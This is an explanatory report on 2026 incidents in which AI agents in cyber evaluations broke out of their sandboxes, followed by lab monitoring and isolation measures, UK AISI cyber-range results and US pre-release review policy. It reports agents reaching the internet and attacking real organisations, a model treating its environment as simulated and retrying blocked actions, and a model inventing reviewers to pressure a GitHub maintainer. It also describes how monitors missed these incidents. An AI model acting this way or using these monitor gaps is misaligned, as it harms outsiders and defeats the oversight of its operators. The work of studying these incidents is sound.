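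Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in its incidents, but gives no detection rate. The claim is plausible because the models had internet access that they were not supposed to have, and a monitor can check for that without judging intent. The result is weaker evidence about a test like AISI's in July, in which the agents were allowed to use the internet and never tried to break out, because a monitor there has to determine whether a given message to a stranger is part of the task.

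Anthropic gives much more detail on the monitors it did not build for this purpose. One, an offline monitor, reads transcripts after the fact. It uses Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behavior, then applies a second filter. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated these statements as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

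A model's reasoning can help a monitor detect harm. The monitor caught the incident with the internal research model only because the model identified the harm in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the actions or their results. Without access to the reasoning, a monitor would have missed this incident, although it would have caught the one with Mythos 5. Running two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, seems the natural solution, but it would also produce more false alarms. Anthropic has added another offline monitor aimed at incidents like these and is working on making the original harder to persuade.

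Anthropic also tried auto mode, a feature of its coding product that checks each action before it runs. The results varied a lot:

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action and met another block |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

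The research model's figure may be low because the instructions told auto mode not to block the intended parts of a capture-the-flag task, and the model's attack looked much like one. Mythos 5's reaction to the blocks is a good reason to end the whole run, as Anthropic's live monitor does, because a model that stays in the exercise can keep looking for a version of the action that gets through.

OpenAI's estimate also depends on whether a monitor can trust the agents' reasoning. Its agents wrote quite openly about cheating, which makes them easier to catch than a model that has convinced itself that nothing is real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

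Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the labs quickly tightened restrictions after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the models. The published evidence seems to support this. The companies can describe in detail which connections they have closed, but their only evidence that the monitors work is a few reruns of old cases.

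### Which measures would have stopped which incidents

The entries below are judgements based on the published accounts, because nobody has repeated the three kinds of incident with all the new rules in place. The columns cover, in order, OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the tests on Irregular's machines, and AISI's test.

| Measure | Escape (OpenAI) | Connection left open by mistake (Irregular) | Access granted on purpose (AISI) |
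|---|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | No, the agents had no direct access | Only if someone had checked it | Yes |
| Access keys outside the sandbox | No | No | No |
| Virtual machines | No, the package store was still reachable | No | No, AISI already used them |
| Two independent network layers | Only without an exception for the store | Probably, if the second layer was closed | No, both would have allowed access |
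| Shared services removed or isolated | Probably | No | No, the agents used public websites |
| Settings verified before each run | No, the settings were as intended | Yes | No |
| Supervised attempt to escape | Probably, given enough time | Perhaps | No |
| Tasks confirmed solvable | Probably far fewer agents involved | In some cases, but two tasks broke partway through | In some runs |
| Scope stated as an instruction | Unlikely, many agents ignored it | Probably in most cases | Often, but not always |
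| Real-time monitor with power to stop | Probably, if staff acted | Probably | Probably, but this is the hardest case to judge |

An organization that fixed only the cause of its own incident would still be vulnerable to the causes of the others. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, but this did not protect the maintainer on GitHub. Daily checks of OpenAI's settings in July would not have revealed a problem, because the settings were as OpenAI intended.

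A real-time monitor is the only measure with a decent chance of working in all three columns, but it also has the weakest evidence behind it, so it would be unwise to loosen the network rules because a good monitor is in place. Keeping access keys out of the sandbox would have stopped none of the incidents, but it takes little effort and removes a different danger.

### What the rules cost

The most visible effect was delay. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23 and had resumed both internal and external ones by August 31. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August, pending manual review or a better classifier. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and by July 25 it had stopped all work with the research model and the models derived from it. OpenAI did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber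 evaluations to restart.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months, and describes the work that allowed it to resume most of its testing as a first phase. Two months is fairly long given how quickly models improved on AISI's ranges during 2026. If developers keep releasing models during a pause like this, the public gets models that nobody has examined as closely. Pausing was still the right decision, because AISI could not tell whether its next test would attack someone.

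The rules also make tests less realistic, though AISI hopes fine-grained network controls will preserve most of the realism it needs. Testers can avoid some of the loss, for example by giving an agent saved web pages so that it can read documentation, but they can't use those pages to test whether it would find something published that morning.

Irregular's existing tools already produced false alarms, and these may turn out to be the harder problem to solve. In the three transcripts that Anthropic checked, the classifiers for its released models triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of the instructions because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic showed the classifiers only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns, including many before the model had reached the internet. These classifiers would have stopped nearly every legitimate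 test as well as every incident.

Even a far more accurate monitor could raise too many false alarms. At Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 simulations, a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of runs would stop at least a hundred harmless runs for every real incident. Staff who clear a hundred false alarms in a row will find it hard to take the next alarm seriously, and something similar may have happened at OpenAI in June.

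Stopped runs also affect the score. If the monitor ends a run because the model was attacking its target in an unusual way, the tester can't tell whether the model would have succeeded. Testers removed the ordinary classifiers because of the same problem. Anthropic's live monitor should affect scores less, because it looks for attempts to leave the environment and ignores the hacking inside it. Anthropic has not published how often the monitor is wrong.

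### The missing standard

Irregular promised an open white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, including when to allow internet access, but does not appear to have published it by early December. The paper would be useful because Irregular tests models for several of the largest developers and has seen more test set-ups than any one of them.

There is no shared industry standard either. The closest thing from a government is Australia's November 12 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests of hacking ability with the safeguards reduced or switched off. It advises the senior staff who authorize these tests to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. That advice would have helped AISI in July, when it had thought mainly about the danger to its own systems. But it is only guidance, and companies in other countries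 can ignore it.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI says it will work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not want to impose requirements on them. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes its taskforce in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Developers, evaluators and security specialists on the taskforce are working on how outsiders can safely access frontier models.

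Anthropic's rules may come closest to a working standard for now, because testers that want its unreleased models without safeguards have a strong reason to accept them. A firm that tests models for several developers might well apply the same rules to all its tests, if only to avoid maintaining two systems. Anthropic plans to refine the rules with its partners and extend them beyond evaluations, starting with the organizations that have access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

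## What UK government testers measure

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had to tighten its own isolation after July, but it publishes some of the best evidence on how well frontier models can hack. It has tracked this ability since 2023, starting with questions in a chat window and moving to capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges as the models improved.

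### How AISI gets access

AISI tests some models before release and others afterwards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of the model, which AISI tested from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published the model's system card, its account of the model's abilities and risks, on November 17.

Four days is a tight schedule for this test. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, typically needed almost two days to finish a single run. At that speed, testers have time for one batch of runs and perhaps a second, but not to find a fault in the test, fix it and start again.

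AISI usually tests models with the developers' classifiers off, but for its December results it says it disabled the models' "cyber safeguards", a broader term. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) takes this to include the training that makes a model refuse to help with hacking. If so, AISI removed more than it had in July, when it still relied on the models' alignment training to prevent misbehaviour.

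AISI publishes its results under its own name on its website, but it did not state in its April post on Mythos Preview or its August incident report whether a developer can review, delay or cut what it writes. It seems to have a fair amount of freedom, since in August it described in detail how an Anthropic model had tried to deceive a stranger. But developers decide whether AISI gets early access to their next model. METR has admitted that a similar dependence affected how it drafted its report on OpenAI, and AISI may well feel the same pressure.

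### What a government tester adds

The most obvious advantage of testing by AISI is independence, since AISI sells neither models nor testing. A developer that rates its own model has a stake in the result, because a high rating means more expensive safeguards and possibly a later release. Contractors like Irregular are further removed, but the developers are their customers.

AISI can also draw on the government's security specialists. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built its hardest range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. A developer could also hire SpecterOps, but would find it harder to get the NCSC to check its practice network.

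AISI can give the same tasks to models from competing companies. In an April 30 report, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Developers' own scores are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tasks, time limits and control software.

GPT-5.5's lead is too small to mean much. Earlier the same month, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Its two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than GPT-5.5's lead, though the sets of tasks may not have been identical. The safest reading is that the models were about equally good, a useful finding that neither company could have established alone.

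AISI compares models' behavior as well as their ability. A high score on a range shows what somebody could do with the model. A high rate of simulated attacks on outsiders is a separate problem, because it shows what the model might do without being asked.

### The April result

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

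These numbers depend partly on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more tokens.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the equipment, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

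The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, three more than the earlier version, and also completed Cooling Tower. With only ten runs per version, the difference could easily be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower suggests that the model had improved. Anthropic gave the later version to its partners, so a reader who had seen only AISI's first post would have underestimated the model that people outside Anthropic were using. This can happen whenever a developer keeps training a model while someone else is testing it.

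In April, AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned to build test ranges with proper defences, including staff or software that would respond to an attack in progress.

### The December result

Zero Energy, the range in AISI's December report, has some of those defences. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and followed many of the practices it would recommend to a real company.

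In The Last Ones, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy has no such route. The agents received a goal, which was to gain administrator control over the research part of the network, and had to work out for themselves whether and how they could reach it. AISI gave this test to three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
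| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure, unrelated to the model, cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building the range's network, and nobody has published how long a human team would need to break into it. Thesis9 is therefore right that some newspapers were confused when they compared those five months with the model's five hours.

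AISI was most struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test these, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it on its ranges before.

The result surprised AISI, which had expected the range to remain a useful test for much longer. When two models solve every run, AISI can compare them only on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly better on both, and its runs cost well under half as much as its predecessor's. But AISI cannot measure how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can calculate how much models improved between April and December. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy but has not yet published any results for them, so the range cannot yet be used to compare companies.

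### The limits of the December result

The most important limitation is that no security team or AI system watched Zero Energy's network for the intruder and responded, though its machines had automated protection. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone tried to remove them.

Evasion may be a relative weakness. Irregular, a private tester, found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on its separate tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. AISI's Zero Energy range, which separates the two models completely, does not test evasion, so a range with active defenders might show a smaller gap between them.

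AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range's internal network, which gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. The models had no login details, but they could skip the first stage, in which an attacker breaks in from outside. AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. Real attackers often get one, for example by tricking an employee, so this is still a realistic test of the later stages. However, it is much weaker evidence that the models could have broken in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

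Other features of the range made it easier to attack, or at least less typical. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. Some of these differences could have made the attack harder, since a large and messy network has more openings for an intruder.

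AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better control software, a larger budget or a skilled human working with the model could all improve on them. That is true of the models' general ability, but less clearly true of this score, because the head start and the lack of defenders both raised it. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, whom most organisations should probably worry about first.

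Even with these limits, twelve successes in twelve runs is a strong result. The $168 cost would hardly deter a criminal who got hold of the same model without its safeguards.

### How AISI isolated the December runs

AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy tests, unlike in July. The agents could not download tools, so they built missing ones and repaired broken ones.

The two Astra models solved the range despite the closed network, so the restriction did not hide the ability AISI wanted to measure in them. It may have held back GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI's explanations for Sol's failure are time, tokens and prompting. If the strongest models can show their full ability offline, or enough of it to reach the top rating, the realism argument for open internet access in ordinary capability tests looks weaker than it did in the summer.

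Closing the network was especially important for this range because AISI could not know the task was solvable until a model solved it. After the July incident, AISI had promised to check that its tasks are solvable by the intended route, but this range had no planted way in, so it had no intended route. In ExploitGym and in AISI's July test, agents that thought their tasks were impossible had often looked for a solution elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, so it was in a similar position, but it had no internet to search.

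The setup error affected what the models could reach inside the range but does not appear to have weakened the isolation. Still, it is the same kind of mistake as those at Irregular, and AISI made it on a range that it had spent months securing and that outside specialists had reviewed.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model qualifies if it can carry out zero-day attacks on many critical systems, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

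Thesis9 reports that AISI's evidence concerns the new kind of attack. The models were given only a goal and did original work to reach it without help. It is more debatable whether Zero Energy counts as a hardened target, because it had no defenders and the models had a head start. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and it could still be right if AISI's range was well protected but not fully hardened. The framework's wording, as OpenAI quotes it, doesn't define how well protected a target must be to count as hardened.

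OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical by September 2, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, so the rating did not depend on the public support AISI gave it three months later in its December report. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same rating at its launch, two weeks before AISI published. AISI added a second opinion from a body with no product to sell. This is useful because a developer might exaggerate a model's danger to advertise its power, or play it down to release the model sooner.

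OpenAI released both models to the public despite the rating, with stronger safeguards. It trained GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI sets stricter limits on the model and monitors more of the users' activity.

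That is a large improvement, but about one in twelve requests still got through on that test, and a persistent attacker can keep trying. Monitoring therefore has to catch much of what the refusals miss.

OpenAI also added controls on its own use of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety overview describes monitoring of the model's complete runs, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block the model before staff use it. After July, these controls look at least as important as those on customers' use.

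OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help after AISI had tested the pre-release version, and that it vets anyone who wants broader access. OpenAI offers a version that refuses fewer hacking requests only to approved security professionals, through a programme called Daybreak, and still monitors its use. AISI's findings could have influenced the launch, since the tests came first. But OpenAI had already treated the previous Astra as Critical, so it would probably have tightened the safeguards anyway.

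AISI ran its range test with the safeguards switched off, so the result shows how much damage could follow if they failed. A release decision also depends on how likely they are to fail, which the test did not measure. The 91.5% figure that bears on that likelihood is OpenAI's own.

The UK government also uses these results to warn organisations that might be attacked. In its response to the December report, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC says that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. This warning is useful whatever OpenAI decides, since other developers will probably reach the same level.

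### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to selected partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most important software.

AISI published its evaluation after that announcement, so the published result cannot have caused the restriction. AISI may have privately told Anthropic something beforehand, but in its post it does not claim any part in the decision or discuss how Anthropic should release the model.

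Epoch AI reports that some sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support both sides. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which supports Anthropic's claim that it was a real advance. But within weeks GPT-5.5 did just as well on the capture-the-flag tasks, so if Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, it was not the only such model for long.

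OpenAI nevertheless launched GPT-5.5. Two companies can evidently make different decisions after their models get similar scores from the same government tester. AISI measures the ability, and each developer decides how much ability is too much and which safeguards make up for it.

### Inspecting the developer's own isolation

AISI designs its own ranges, so its range results do not show how well a developer isolates its own tests. Zero Energy, for example, measures what GPT-6.2 Astra can do but does not test OpenAI's sandboxes. Even a flawless test of GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI in June would not have revealed that agents inside OpenAI were reaching the internet through a shared package store.

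Testing before release would also have missed the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never planned to release it. In its August report, AISI warned that harm can come from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

To inspect a developer's isolation, a government tester would need a different kind of access. It would need to see the network rules, shared services and logs, and have permission to let a model try to break out. AISI has much of the necessary skill, having written sandboxing tools that other testers use. Its record in July counts against it, though it has since had to learn what goes wrong.

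Neither AISI's April post nor its August incident report describes an inspection like this at a developer. No government ran the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, and the inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October a group led by two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, urged developers to strengthen their sandboxes and recommended independent testing. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer can still deny outsiders access to its sandboxes.

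## Government access to models before release in the United States

Formally, the US government needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary system of early access. By the end of the month, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a launch.

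### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and refocused it on national security risks, such as hacking, and on American competitiveness.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers.

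*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published by OpenAI in September 2025, describes how CAISI's cyber testing led to a repair in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so that the testers could learn how the product worked, and CAISI later attacked the released version. It found two new weaknesses that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections made the weaknesses useless, but CAISI found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

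The repair was quick because CAISI could tell the engineers exactly what was wrong. But this test measured how well a product resists attackers, while the June order is mostly about how well a model can attack.

### What the June order provides

Trump had postponed an earlier signing less than two weeks before. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he worried a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. A commenter quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* compared the signed order with a leaked draft and found one major difference, a review period of 30 days instead of 90.

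In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, Trump gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the system. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three departments must consult several other offices, including NIST. The text does not name CAISI, which is a little odd, since CAISI already had agreements with two of the developers and had tested their models.

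These agencies run a classified benchmarking process that measures how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The definition considers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen calls this definition the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. AISI's results help explain the difficulty. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached AISI's token limit, so whether a model crosses a threshold could depend on how many tokens it is given.

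Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

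The text counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release, although news reports and law firms often count from the latter. "Up to" 30 days also sets no minimum, so the period could be as short as three days. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, that the definition may be too narrow, and that major developers may decline to take part.

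Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its power over exports. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

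Anthropic turned both models off for everyone late that Friday, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The company said it did this to ensure compliance. It had little time to do anything more selective. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing the government for records, states that Anthropic had ninety minutes' notice.

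Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government cited national security but did not publish the order. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. But in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said it wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

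Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the less charitable explanation that the administration was not seriously frightened by the models and was continuing a feud with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude. The feud was real, but outsiders cannot check this explanation while the order and the evidence behind it remain secret.

The government first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners, whose names it did not disclose. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would begin restoring access on July 1.

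Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances led officials to withdraw the restrictions. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case what would cause a model to be withdrawn or allow it to return.

The legal basis was also shaky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a strained fit. A foreigner could potentially obtain controlled information by using a model, but that information doesn't exist until the model writes it, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that such potential access does not count as a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May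 2025. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, which left courts little time to consider these issues.

The order was also a blunt way to reduce risk. Read literally, it would have kept AISI's staff, most of whom are presumably foreign nationals, from testing the models. And it restricted who could use Mythos 5 without changing how the model behaved. Less than four weeks after the government lifted the restrictions, the model invented reviewers to pressure a stranger on GitHub, in a test conducted by an allied government.

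### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, after showing the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. It agreed because it thought this was the best way to get wider access approved. The administration made the request without any public order, and it does not seem to have publicly explained what worried it about GPT-5.6. The most likely reason is national security, which it cited for Anthropic's models.

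On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. OpenAI had waited 12 days.

The GPT-5.6 case only partly answers whether the government had singled Anthropic out, though the journalist Timothy B. Lee treats it as the answer in Lee (2026), *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Both companies had to restrict their newest models, but the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after its own. A government with a grudge could have acted this way, but so could one that was improvising its policy and had learned from the mess two weeks earlier.

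### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order creates no license, in the sense of permission that someone must get before doing something. In a post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI.

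Critics on the left and right think the voluntary system is a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order had really established involuntary preapproval. The longest case is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but thinks the steps together amount to one. He says OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 just after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

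Conner overstates the conflict in calling the June 12 action a stark contradiction of the order. Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and the Commerce Department was using a separate power that Section 5 leaves alone. But if officials can restrict a model under another law whenever they like, the order's promise not to require a license gives developers very little protection.

The table compares the order with the events of June and July.

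| Feature of a licensing system | In the order | In June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must submit a model for review | No | No known general requirement |
| Government can stop or limit a release | No | Yes, by order for Anthropic and by request for OpenAI |
| Government decides when the limit ends | No | Yes for Anthropic, and in effect for OpenAI |
| Government has a say in who gets early access | Yes, if the developer takes part | Yes |
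| Published criteria, deadlines and appeals | No | No |

The critics were mostly right about those few weeks. Anthropic literally faced a license requirement until Lutnick's letter lifted it. OpenAI could perhaps have refused, but it was not choosing freely, because it had just watched a competitor lose its best products at ninety minutes' notice.

The claim is harder to judge for the period since August, when the framework came into use. Outsiders do not know whether any developer has declined a review or what happened if one did. OpenAI has since released two models that it rates Critical for cybersecurity, so the system has not kept even the models most capable of hacking from the public. It may have delayed their release or led to changes in their safeguards, but neither OpenAI nor the government has published an account of either.

 

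Unlike applicants under a proper licensing system, developers are not currently told what they must show and cannot challenge a refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The critics disagree about the remedy. Conner wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* criticizes the order for creating the structure for mandatory review but ruling such review out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about the leverage any government gains when it can hold up a company's revenue, since officials could use it to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

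### The seven pages nobody can read

On August 3, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finalized the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would get the details.

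Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, and sued on September 1. The group also wanted to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government refused all of it on October 30 (The Information, November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

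Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list of withheld records that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited a draft executive order from May 24 as the legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government took those names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

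The government was clearing companies' customers five weeks before it finished the framework, and it continued to do so afterwards. This timing is useful evidence in the argument over licensing.

The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and cites commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Protect Democracy had argued beforehand that the order classifies only the benchmarking, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. It is reasonable to protect confidential customer lists, but harder to see why all seven pages of the rules need the same protection.

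### What secrecy does to a test

It makes sense to keep the test tasks secret because a developer could otherwise train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then mean little. Publishing detailed results could also show attackers which systems a model can break into. AISI publishes its scores but not the solutions to its ranges.

But AISI also publishes its mistakes. Its December report disclosed that a setup error gave the models a head start, so readers can discount the result. If the NSA made the same error, no outsider would find out, and a developer might have to delay a model because of a faulty score.

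Under this system, the public also cannot tell from a model's release whether it passed a review, the NSA decided that it wasn't covered, or the developer never submitted it. A hospital choosing between two models would not know which of these applied to either one. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently doesn't prevent all such sharing, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November.

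Secrecy can also hinder repairs. CAISI's finding about ChatGPT Agent led to a repair in a day because the people who could fix the product knew the details. But most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, according to a critic quoted in the LessWrong post. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so some engineers may still learn what went wrong.

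The government can still get some value from a secret test, for example by strengthening its own systems before a model comes out. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the attack benchmarks classified while publishing a simpler measure that developers can use to determine whether they face a review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions. Publishing the rules and the list of reviewed models would reveal few secrets, if any, and address most of the complaints.

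### Access that comes after the dangerous tests

Even a well-run and public review would come late, because the government gets access at most 30 days before a planned release. Developers test a model's hacking ability while they are still building it, and the July escape happened in one of those internal tests.

If the framework had existed in the spring, a full 30-day review of GPT-5.6 before its limited release on June 26 would have begun on May 27. By then, agents in OpenAI's research environment had already found a way onto the internet. Testers with only a copy of GPT-5.6 could not have seen this happen.

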